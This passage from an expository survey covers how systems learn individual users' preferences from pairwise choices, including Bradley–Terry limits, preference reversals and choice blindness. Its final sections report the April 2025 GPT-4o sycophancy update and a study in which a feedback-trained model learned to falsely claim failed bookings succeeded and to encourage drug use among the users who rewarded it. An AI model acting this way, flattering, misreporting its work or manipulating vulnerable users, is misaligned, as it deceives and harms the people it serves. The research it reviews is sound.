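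Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in training in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. Their model predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube, and a truthful judge said which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. The researchers drew 80% of the outcomes from the model's own predictions. In 107 of 153 test conditions, the order that the training objective favours no longer matched the Borda scores. Training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the simulation. This shift was at most 1.4 points when another model learned from the same comparisons with a formula that accounted for the judge's rule.

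More data removes only part of the error. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in predicted chances from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed a Bradley–Terry model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not. The fitted utilities approached the same values in both cases, so they could not be used to detect that the model was wrong.

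Pukdee and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry model holds if the winning and losing answers to a question are drawn independently. They warn that it may fail when, for example, someone makes the better answer by editing the worse one. T-POP also makes its second answer depend on the first, so the proof doesn't cover its comparisons.

### Testing for a preference with a bandit's data

Adaptive choice can also mislead someone who only wants to know whether people prefer one option to another. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, and a system shows them once, then drops A if it loses or shows the pair once more if it wins. A's recorded win rate is then 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The average is 37.5%, although A's true chance of winning is 50%. A bandit creates a similar bias on a larger scale because it stops showing options that start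 badly, so later comparisons can't correct for early losses that were due to chance.

Saxena, Chen and Liu (2021), in *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits*, measured the effect in simulated educational experiments. They compared Double Thompson Sampling with showing random pairs, for three or five options, and applied an ordinary significance test to every pair. They ran 5,000 simulations for each setting. Double Thompson Sampling had much lower regret and gave almost every simulated student the best option. But it produced more false positives when all the options were equally good. When the options did differ, it needed more students to detect the differences, because it collects little data on the weaker options. The results were similar with rankers from a Microsoft search data set.

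A Bayesian posterior doesn't have this problem if its model is correct. The probability of the user's picks, given the pairs shown, is the same whether the system chose those pairs in advance or in response to earlier picks. If the model is wrong, the problem returns because the estimate depends on the mix of pairs. The system can guard against both problems by showing random pairs in a fixed share of comparisons and using only these for tests and for checking the model. This makes the user read more poor answers, which the bandit was designed to avoid.

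### Choices that go round in circles

One person's choices can form a cycle even if the person's situation never changes. Suppose three answers differ in accuracy and length:

| Answer | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 300 words |
| B | 7 | 200 words |
| C | 6 | 100 words |

The user doesn't notice a one-point difference in accuracy and picks the shorter answer, but notices a two-point difference and picks the more accurate one. The user therefore picks B over A, C over B, and A over C, which is a cycle. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) likewise attribute cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons.

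Each answer wins one comparison and loses one, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same utility. It therefore predicts that the user will choose either answer in a pair with probability 1/2, even though the user always chooses the same one.

A model can allow for cycles by adding a second part to the formula. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, start from the log-odds of each choice, ln(p / (1 − p)). They split these into a difference between two utilities and a cyclic part. With three options, the cyclic part is the average of the log-odds around the loop. For the rankers, it works out as follows:

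| Choice | Log-odds | Difference in utility | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.04 | −0.94 | 0.98 |
| B over C | 2.94 | 1.96 | 0.98 |
| C over A | −0.04 | −1.02 | 0.98 |

B has the highest utility and the highest Borda score, but A still narrowly beats B because of the cyclic part. The table also shows that choices can have a large cyclic part without forming a complete cycle.

This flexibility needs a lot of data. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, and the cyclic parts add 171 free numbers to the 19 that describe the utilities. Okahara and colleagues use a prior that keeps the cyclic parts close to zero unless there is strong evidence against this, so after ten comparisons the model would behave much like an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. They applied the model to records of dominance among animals, where the same individuals meet repeatedly, but not to people's choices between answers.

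Raheja and Pochhi describe another approach, Nash learning, which looks for a way of answering that wins at least half of its comparisons against any alternative. It doesn't estimate utilities. For the rankers, this means always showing A, and for the user with the cycle, showing each of the three answers a third of the time. That is a fair compromise between the three comparisons, but it doesn't identify which answer would serve the user best.

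### What the user wants and how the user errs

So far the user's choices have reflected what they wanted at the time. If people can also choose wrongly, we can't tell their wants from their errors by looking at their choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, including mistaken ones. Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

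The simplest example is a person who tends to choose the opposite of what they want. In the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying every utility by −1 reverses the user's preferences, and multiplying β by −1 makes the user tend to pick the worse answer. Doing both leaves every choice probability unchanged. More comparisons therefore can't distinguish a user who likes short answers and usually picks them from a user who likes long answers but usually picks short ones.

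Preferring the simpler explanation does little to rule out the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Other odd explanations are also short, such as that the person wants nothing and just follows fixed habits, or that they want to do exactly what they do and never make a mistake.

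The paper also argues that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than these odd ones, since it must include every human bias. This claim is less secure, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. Human motives and biases are complicated, but they might still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. Physicists similarly prefer simple laws, even though someone could always replace a law with a list of everything that happens. The example with the minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

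Which explanation is right doesn't matter if the system only predicts the next pick, but it matters when the system decides what to serve, because the two explanations then imply opposite answers. It is implausible that users consistently pick the length they dislike, but the same problem arises in more realistic cases. Suppose a user keeps picking the more confident of two answers about a medical symptom. The user may like confidence, or may want the truth and mistake confidence for a sign of it. In the first case the system should write more confidently, and in the second it should write more accurately, even if this makes the answer sound less certain.

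### Assumptions and evidence that can help

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Even the very weak assumption that people pick what they want more often than not rules out the user who always chooses the opposite of what they want. It doesn't help with the confident medical answer, because that error is systematic.

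A small error in the assumptions can mislead a system a little or a lot, depending on the error. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that none of three standard models of behaviour is robust to arbitrarily small changes in what the person does.

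A rough idea of the person's bias can still help. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this in simulations, including one of a driver who plans only a short way ahead. The system's inferences were very poor when it treated the driver as rational apart from random errors, but much better when it knew the driver was short-sighted, even if it was wrong about the details. For the medical answers, this suggests modelling the pull of a confident tone directly, even if its exact strength is unknown.

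Evidence other than choices can show how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that fitting numerical ratings by least squares recovers average utility, which would correctly put B ahead of A for the hurried user. But this works only if the user rates both situations on the same scale.

The time a person takes to choose is another source of information, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to learn from easy choices, whose outcomes alone give little information about how strong the preference is. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the idea with a method in which small errors in the model of response times don't bias the estimated preference.

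In the example, the user should choose slowly between A and B when in a hurry, because the two are then nearly equal, and quickly when there is time. Real users may well do the reverse, since a person in a hurry does everything faster. Decision time is also hard to measure, because reading two long answers takes far longer than deciding between them.

The most direct solution is to find out which situation the user is in. With that information, a system can show A when the user is in a hurry and B otherwise, for an average utility of 1. It doesn't need to measure how strong either preference is, because it never has to choose one answer for both situations. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) takes this approach where the system can observe the relevant circumstances, and learns how the distribution of preferences changes with them.

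In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues tested how well scoring models use such information. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two answers depends entirely on a stated context, such as whether an essay on pineapple pizza should cover nutrition or economics. A small scoring model agreed with the labels 51% of the time without the context, 87% with it, and 98.5% after training on similar examples. However, the researchers deliberately made the right choice easy to see once the context was known, and real users rarely describe their situation so clearly.

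Guessing the situation can leave the user worse off than ignoring it. Pitis and colleagues show that the total error is at most the error in predicting choices within a context plus the error in identifying the context, and that the second matters most where preferences are strong. If the system in the example guesses correctly 80% of the time in both situations, the user's average utility is 0.91, compared with 0.94 if it always showed B. Guessing is better than always showing B only if it is right more than 87% of the time, and a system that has seen only choices can't calculate this threshold.

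Recent choices can make the guess more accurate. Pitis and colleagues found that 16 to 32 choices were enough to infer a useful profile of a user, but a lasting profile doesn't record whether the user is in a hurry today. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead uses a few example choices to work out which standard currently applies. In the example, one comparison at the start of each session would be enough, because this user picks A only when in a hurry. But the user would then have to read both answers even when in a hurry.

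## Repeated ratings and swapped choices: do people's preferences hold still?

The hurried user has two clear preferences, one for each situation. Other people's picks may reflect only a weak preference, or none. Someone with no opinion on a matter may still answer when asked, and survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering, so that it depends partly on how the question is asked.

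### Answers without opinions

The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews in which the same Americans had answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and most other people answered more or less at random. If 30% have firm opinions and the other 70% answer at random, half of that 70% will repeat their answer by chance, and 30% plus 35% gives 65%.

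*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) re-examined these surveys and rejected the conclusion, because a person's answers can vary over time even if the attitude is real. Arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that everyone leans one way, with half the public on each side, and gives the answer they lean towards 77% of the time. Then 65% will also take the same side twice. Asking a third time doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because under both of them 47.5% of people give the same answer all three times. A few choices from each chatbot user are ambiguous in the same way.

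Converse had other evidence, however. Answers were much more stable among people who had brought up the subject themselves earlier in the interview.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Constructed preferences can be perfectly steady from one day to the next and still depend on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets such as this one:

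| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. If every bet has a utility, the bet a student chose should also get the higher price. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

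These students weren't indifferent, since they rated their preferences as just as strong when their prices contradicted their choices as when the two agreed. Random mistakes can't explain the result either, because they would cause about as many reversals in each direction. Students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in only 3.1%.

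Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript in which one student faced a similar pair of bets. The student chose a near-certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600 points all three times. When asked to price each bet three times, the student priced the safe bet at 400 points every time and the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating either question alone would have suggested a stable preference, but the choices favored the safe bet while the prices favored the riskier one.

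This happens because people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chances of winning count for more. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a test of this idea that used prizes such as a cinema pass, which are harder to convert into a price. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists tried to remove the effect with larger stakes and clearer instructions, but it persisted. It disappeared only in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

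*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews cases in which people prefer one option when they see two side by side, and the other when they judge each alone. This could also happen with AI answers. A user who sees two answers together can easily tell which is longer, but might not notice the length of either one alone. UserAlign and T-POP learn from pairs of answers and then serve a single answer, so the preference they learn may not be the one that matters when the user reads it.

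### Different scores for the same answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both problems in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on people's judgments. They used two public data sets with scores of up to 100. In PRISM, people scored a chatbot's answers, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers compared pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

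Many of these gaps may be justified. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the two answers weren't identical, so one may have deserved a higher score. The PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of prompts, each scored by many people, and the researchers judged only three to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. For the three equivalent pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

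In the paper's appendix, the 15-point test finds gaps in 55% of a much larger set of PRISM pairs. The rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts (54%) and identical ones (55%). If the gaps came mainly from people contradicting themselves, the rate should change with prompt similarity. Since it barely does, the rate probably reflects how widely people's scores vary in general.

The best evidence is a set of 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to an identical answer from the same model to an identical prompt. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by likely cause:

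| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about whether you can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled attitude | 1 | An answer that agrees with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

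These cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also used their own judgment to assign causes, typically calling a case a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible reason to have a preference. It isn't surprising, then, that they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in that category.

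All of these are ratings, not choices between two answers. To give a rating, people also have to decide what the numbers mean, and their use of the scale can change from day to day. Someone who scores an answer 80 one day and 60 the next may still prefer it to the same alternative on both days.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency affects the results. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms participants gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But this analysis measures inconsistency by how much a person's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, adjusted for how that person uses the scale. It can therefore count someone as consistent for giving every fraud prompt a score of 100, and as inconsistent for carefully separating mild requests from serious ones.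 Removing people who make such distinctions would not necessarily improve the data.

The wording of the instructions can also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

### Asking again after three days

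*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

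| First judgment | Preferred the same answer three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Total | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The test is small. The gap of 15 percentage points between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. The 59% has a standard error of about 9 points, so it isn't clearly better than tossing a coin. However, some people who didn't repeat their choice may have switched to "about the same" rather than reversed it.

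If people pick the answer they lean towards with a fixed probability, 74% agreement means they pick it 85% of the time, and 59% agreement means 71%. A strong preference then provides about 0.38 bits of information and a slight one about 0.13 bits, so about three slight preferences provide as much information as one strong one.

This is a problem for methods that end by comparing close pairs, as RUCB and UserAlign do. As poor answers drop out, more of the user's choices will be between answers where one is only "slightly better". UserAlign is the most vulnerable because it treats every pick as error-free.

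Mistakes on close pairs do more harm when the system also uses the choices to estimate weights for future answers, as AMPLe does.

The researchers dealt with this by dropping the slight preferences, which left 291 of the 673 pairs in which participants had preferred one answer. That is reasonable with 87 participants. But a system that learns from one person's ten choices would have too little data left if it dropped half of them, and the close pairs may be the only ones it still needs to settle.

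### Swapping people's choices

In a well-known experiment on choice blindness, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly swapped the photographs, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Wu (2026) tried the same thing with AI answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people each chose the better answer in 20 pairs. After half of these choices, they had to write a reason on a page that showed only the answer they had supposedly picked. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

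Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One person had picked a hesitant explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu takes the result as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering. But a missed swap doesn't prove that the original choice was arbitrary. People may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one if they see both again. They may also notice that something is wrong but trust the page more than their own memory, or simply want to finish the task. The reasons they wrote support this more cautious reading:

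| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to match to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants gave reasons for their real choice more often than for the swapped one, even though only the swapped answer was on the screen. Nine people did not object to any swaps during the task but described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

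Wu didn't ask anyone to choose again, so the experiment doesn't measure how stable the choices were. The swaps came after the choices, so a system that recorded only the choices would have had the right data. The 42 swapped answers that people defended are more a reason for caution about written explanations than about choices. CUPID, for example, relies on users' comments to choose the next pair.

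Swaps can also change what people want. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who had accepted a swapped face tended to carry the false preference into later choices. If a chatbot wrongly infers that a user prefers detailed answers and tells them so, the user might start to choose detailed answers.

### AI judges and wrong labels

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. Wu tested fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 by letting each one choose an answer and then referring matter-of-factly to the other answer as its choice. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The models could reread their first reply, so the test didn't depend on memory. When that reply contained only the choice and no reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose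 from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but said the other answer was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time. Models were more likely to accept a false claim about their choice when their original preference was weak.

Wu then studied what happens when a reward model, which scores answers, learns from wrong labels. Reversing 10% of the labels in a data set of 160,800 choices lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. But the average gap between the scores of the better and worse answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong (33% for a larger model), which a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss.

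Errors on close pairs did the most harm. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps changed the small model's preference in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the 30% with the largest gaps were reversed. However, this experiment exaggerates the effect of undecided people. Someone with no preference between two close answers will choose the "wrong" one about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the close group.

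When half of all labels were reversed at random, they contained no information about which answers people preferred. The small model still tended to score longer answers higher, and choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing one at random. A system that learns from people who have no preference may therefore still favor some answers over others, such as longer ones.

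### Are unstable choices still useful?

Choices that vary can still be worth learning from. Someone who picks answer A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be reasonable. Asked twice, that person would choose the same answer both times 62.5% of the time, below the 68% in the three-day test. The test results are therefore compatible with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, in which people have stable utilities and make random errors.

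People also judge some things much more consistently than others. In PluriHarms, 89% of people gave two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives scores within 15 points of each other, compared with 58% for the two requests about nuclear reactors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences, and worry mainly about judgments that involve values or ambiguous criteria. A choice between a correct explanation and a wrong one is more reliable evidence of a user's preferences than a choice between two tactful answers about politics.

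Another reply is that better statistical models can handle the noise, for example by estimating how consistent each person is. Ghafouri and colleagues object that different causes of noise need different remedies. If someone has no opinion, the system should ignore their answer, but if their opinion depends on the wording, the designer should change the question. A single estimate of noise doesn't show which remedy is needed.

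For a system that serves one user, a user's lack of opinion is the less serious problem. The Bradley–Terry model can represent it by giving both answers the same utility, and the user loses nothing whichever answer the system serves. But a few random choices can look like a preference. Suppose a user doesn't care whether answers contain worked examples and makes ten choices between answers with and without them. There is an 11% chance that the user will pick the same kind at least eight times. The system may then keep serving that kind, even when that means neglecting something the user does care about.

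More choices reduce this risk, unless a habit such as picking the answer on the right consistently affects the picks.

### Bandits for changing preferences

Users also change their minds, and some dueling bandit algorithms allow for this. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) lets the whole table of win rates change from one round to the next.

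Changing preferences require a different measure of success. Suppose a user answers 100 comparisons, preferring short answers to detailed ones 80% of the time in the first half and detailed answers 80% of the time in the second. A system that shows only short answers does as well overall as any system that sticks to one style, so its regret against the best fixed style is zero. *ANACONDA* (2022) points out that comparison with a fixed option becomes meaningless when no single option is good throughout. Dynamic regret instead compares the system with the best option in each round. In each of the last 50 rounds, detailed answers would win with probability 0.8, which is 0.3 above an even split, so the system that shows only short answers has a dynamic regret of 15.

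Saha and Gupta's algorithm runs two learners, one for each side of the duel. Each learner gives every option a weight, tends to pick options with high weights, and raises an option's weight when it wins. After each round, it also adds a small fraction of the total weight to every option, so that an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly if the user starts to like it. Otherwise, its weight would be almost zero and would take very long to grow back.

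Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that dynamic regret is at most

√(S × K × T)

where S is the number of periods with different preferences, K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better. For a tutoring chatbot with six styles, 24 questions and one change of preference, S is 2 and the formula gives 17. But the largest possible regret in 24 rounds is only 12, so the guarantee means nothing for such a short session. The algorithm also has to know S in advance, since otherwise the bound grows in proportion to S instead of its square root.

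*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023) describes another early method that needs to know how much preferences change. The method's guarantee also gets worse with every change in the table, even if the best option stays the same.

A simpler approach is to give old choices less weight. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) develops a version of this for ordinary bandits, not dueling ones. The drawback is that discounting limits how precise the estimates can get. If each choice counts only 90% as much as the one after it, an estimated win rate can never be more precise than an average of 19 choices. For a user with no preference, the estimate would keep drifting, typically about 11 percentage points above or below 50%. It might indicate a preference for short answers one week and long ones the next.

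No algorithm can rule out this mistake from the choices alone. Suppose a user picks the short answer, then the long one, then the long one again, then the short one. The user may have no preference and be choosing at random, or may have a firm preference that changed twice. The second explanation fits the data better because it makes every choice certain, while random choice would produce this sequence with a probability of only 1 in 16. The only argument against it is the assumption that people rarely change their minds so quickly.

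### How a system can check

Repeating a question soon after the first answer helps separate the two explanations. Someone who changed their mind last week should be consistent today, while someone with no opinion will often contradict themselves, unless they remember what they picked. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reduced the effect of memory by waiting before repeating a pair and reversing the order of the two answers. Its annotators were highly consistent. They also passed 31 of 32 attention checks, in which they had to give two identical answers the top score for similarity. But they were judging how similar two answers were, which is probably easier to repeat than a judgment about which one they prefer.

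Measuring each user's consistency separately would take too many repeated questions. If a user's true rate of repeating a choice is 68%, it takes about 31 repeats to distinguish this from random choice with reasonable confidence, three times as many comparisons as UserAlign's food test asked for in total. A designer can instead repeat one or two questions per user and combine the results from many users to learn how reliable the choices are in general and which kinds of pairs people judge least consistently.

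Varying the display order guards against habits that users don't know they have. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson that Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason. If a system puts each answer on a random side, this kind of habit adds noise but doesn't favour either answer. If the system repeats a pair with the sides reversed, a user who always picks the right-hand answer will contradict their earlier choice.

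*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read AI answers before choosing and found no overall tendency to pick the first or the second. People who went back and forth between the answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with other annotators. A system that can follow the user's reading could treat this switching as a sign that the user finds the answers close in quality, without asking another question.

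A "no preference" button lets users report indifference directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18%. With only two buttons, they would have had to pick an answer each time. The system can count such a judgment as half a win for each answer, which moves the answers' estimated utilities closer together. But some users with a weak preference will press the button to avoid thinking about it, so the system will lose some information about those preferences.

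The student with the two bets made the same choice every time, so they would pass all of these checks. To detect that kind of inconsistency, a system has to ask about the same preference in another way. For example, it could show the winning and losing answers on different days and ask the user to rate each one alone.

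## GPT-4o's flattering update: when people choose what serves them badly

A user can pass every consistency check, picking the same answer each time and rating it higher when they see it alone, and still be worse off for having read it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users in its tests had liked it. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered people.

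### How a popular update reached everyone

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals are used to score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). This was an early assessment and didn't quantify each change's contribution. OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

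Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new version to a small share of users. Such tests track thumbs-up ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and how much people use ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on interviews with employees, that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went ahead because users had reacted well.

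The update reached all users by Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the late-March version on Monday. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that this version was also rather sycophantic.

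OpenAI trained one model for everyone, rather than using a dueling bandit to select pairs of answers and learn each user's taste. The case still matters here because users' preferences and return visits both favoured a version that the company soon judged to be harmful. However, the people who complained may not have resembled the people in the test, so the case doesn't show that anyone liked the flattery at first and regretted it later.

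### What flattery does to the person who likes it

Experiments give clearer evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes an example from the study in which someone asked whether it was okay to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

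The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. One also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattering replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

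| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likely to come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The flattering replies, which people rated more highly, also made them less willing to put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

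The difference in quality ratings is modest. In the live chats, the confidence interval implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If they followed a bell curve, a random rating of a flattering chat would be higher than one of a critical chat about 59% of the time. A service with many users could detect a preference of that size in a few hundred comparisons. But each participant saw only one kind of reply, and people who saw both together might recognise the flattery and choose differently.

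The experiments also had no neutral reply, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the effect may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. The live chats also had no outside verdict on who had been at fault, so some participants who became surer of themselves may have been right. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem, and the effects there were larger.

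### How an accurate learner arrives at flattery

A system that learns from one person's choices can reach the same result without making an error. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a friend, and the system can write a flattering answer or a candid one. The user values the flattering answer at 1 and the candid one at 0 when reading them. But the candid answer would lead to an apology, and a month later the user would value it 2 points above the flattering one.

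1. The user compares the two kinds of answer. With β = 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula, they pick the flattering one 73% of the time.
2. After ten comparisons, the user has picked flattery seven times. If the system began with even odds between a user who likes flattery by 1 point and a user who likes candour by 1 point, the odds are now e⁴, or about 55 to 1, in favour of flattery.
3. The system calculates regret from these estimated utilities. A candid answer appears to cost the user 1 point and a flattering one nothing, so a dueling bandit shows candid answers less and less often. A short quiz would end by selecting flattery.
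4. If one of the system's features measures agreement with the user, that feature gets a positive weight. The system then writes more agreeable answers to questions about health or money too.
5. If the system also learns from earlier users, as CODuel does, the next user starts with a prior that favours agreement.

None of these steps accounts for the answer's value a month later. More comparisons would bring the estimated gap closer to 1, the correct figure for what the user likes when choosing. A better algorithm would only reach flattery sooner. The hurried user's choices misled the system because they mixed two situations, but this user is in the same situation every time and wants the same thing.

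One advantage of learning from individuals, rather than training a single model for everyone, is that a user who dislikes flattery can teach the system to stop. But the system will also give the most flattery to the people who respond best to it.

### Finding the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that even a model shared by all users can learn to single out those who reward harmful answers. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned errors the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such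 as drug use. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

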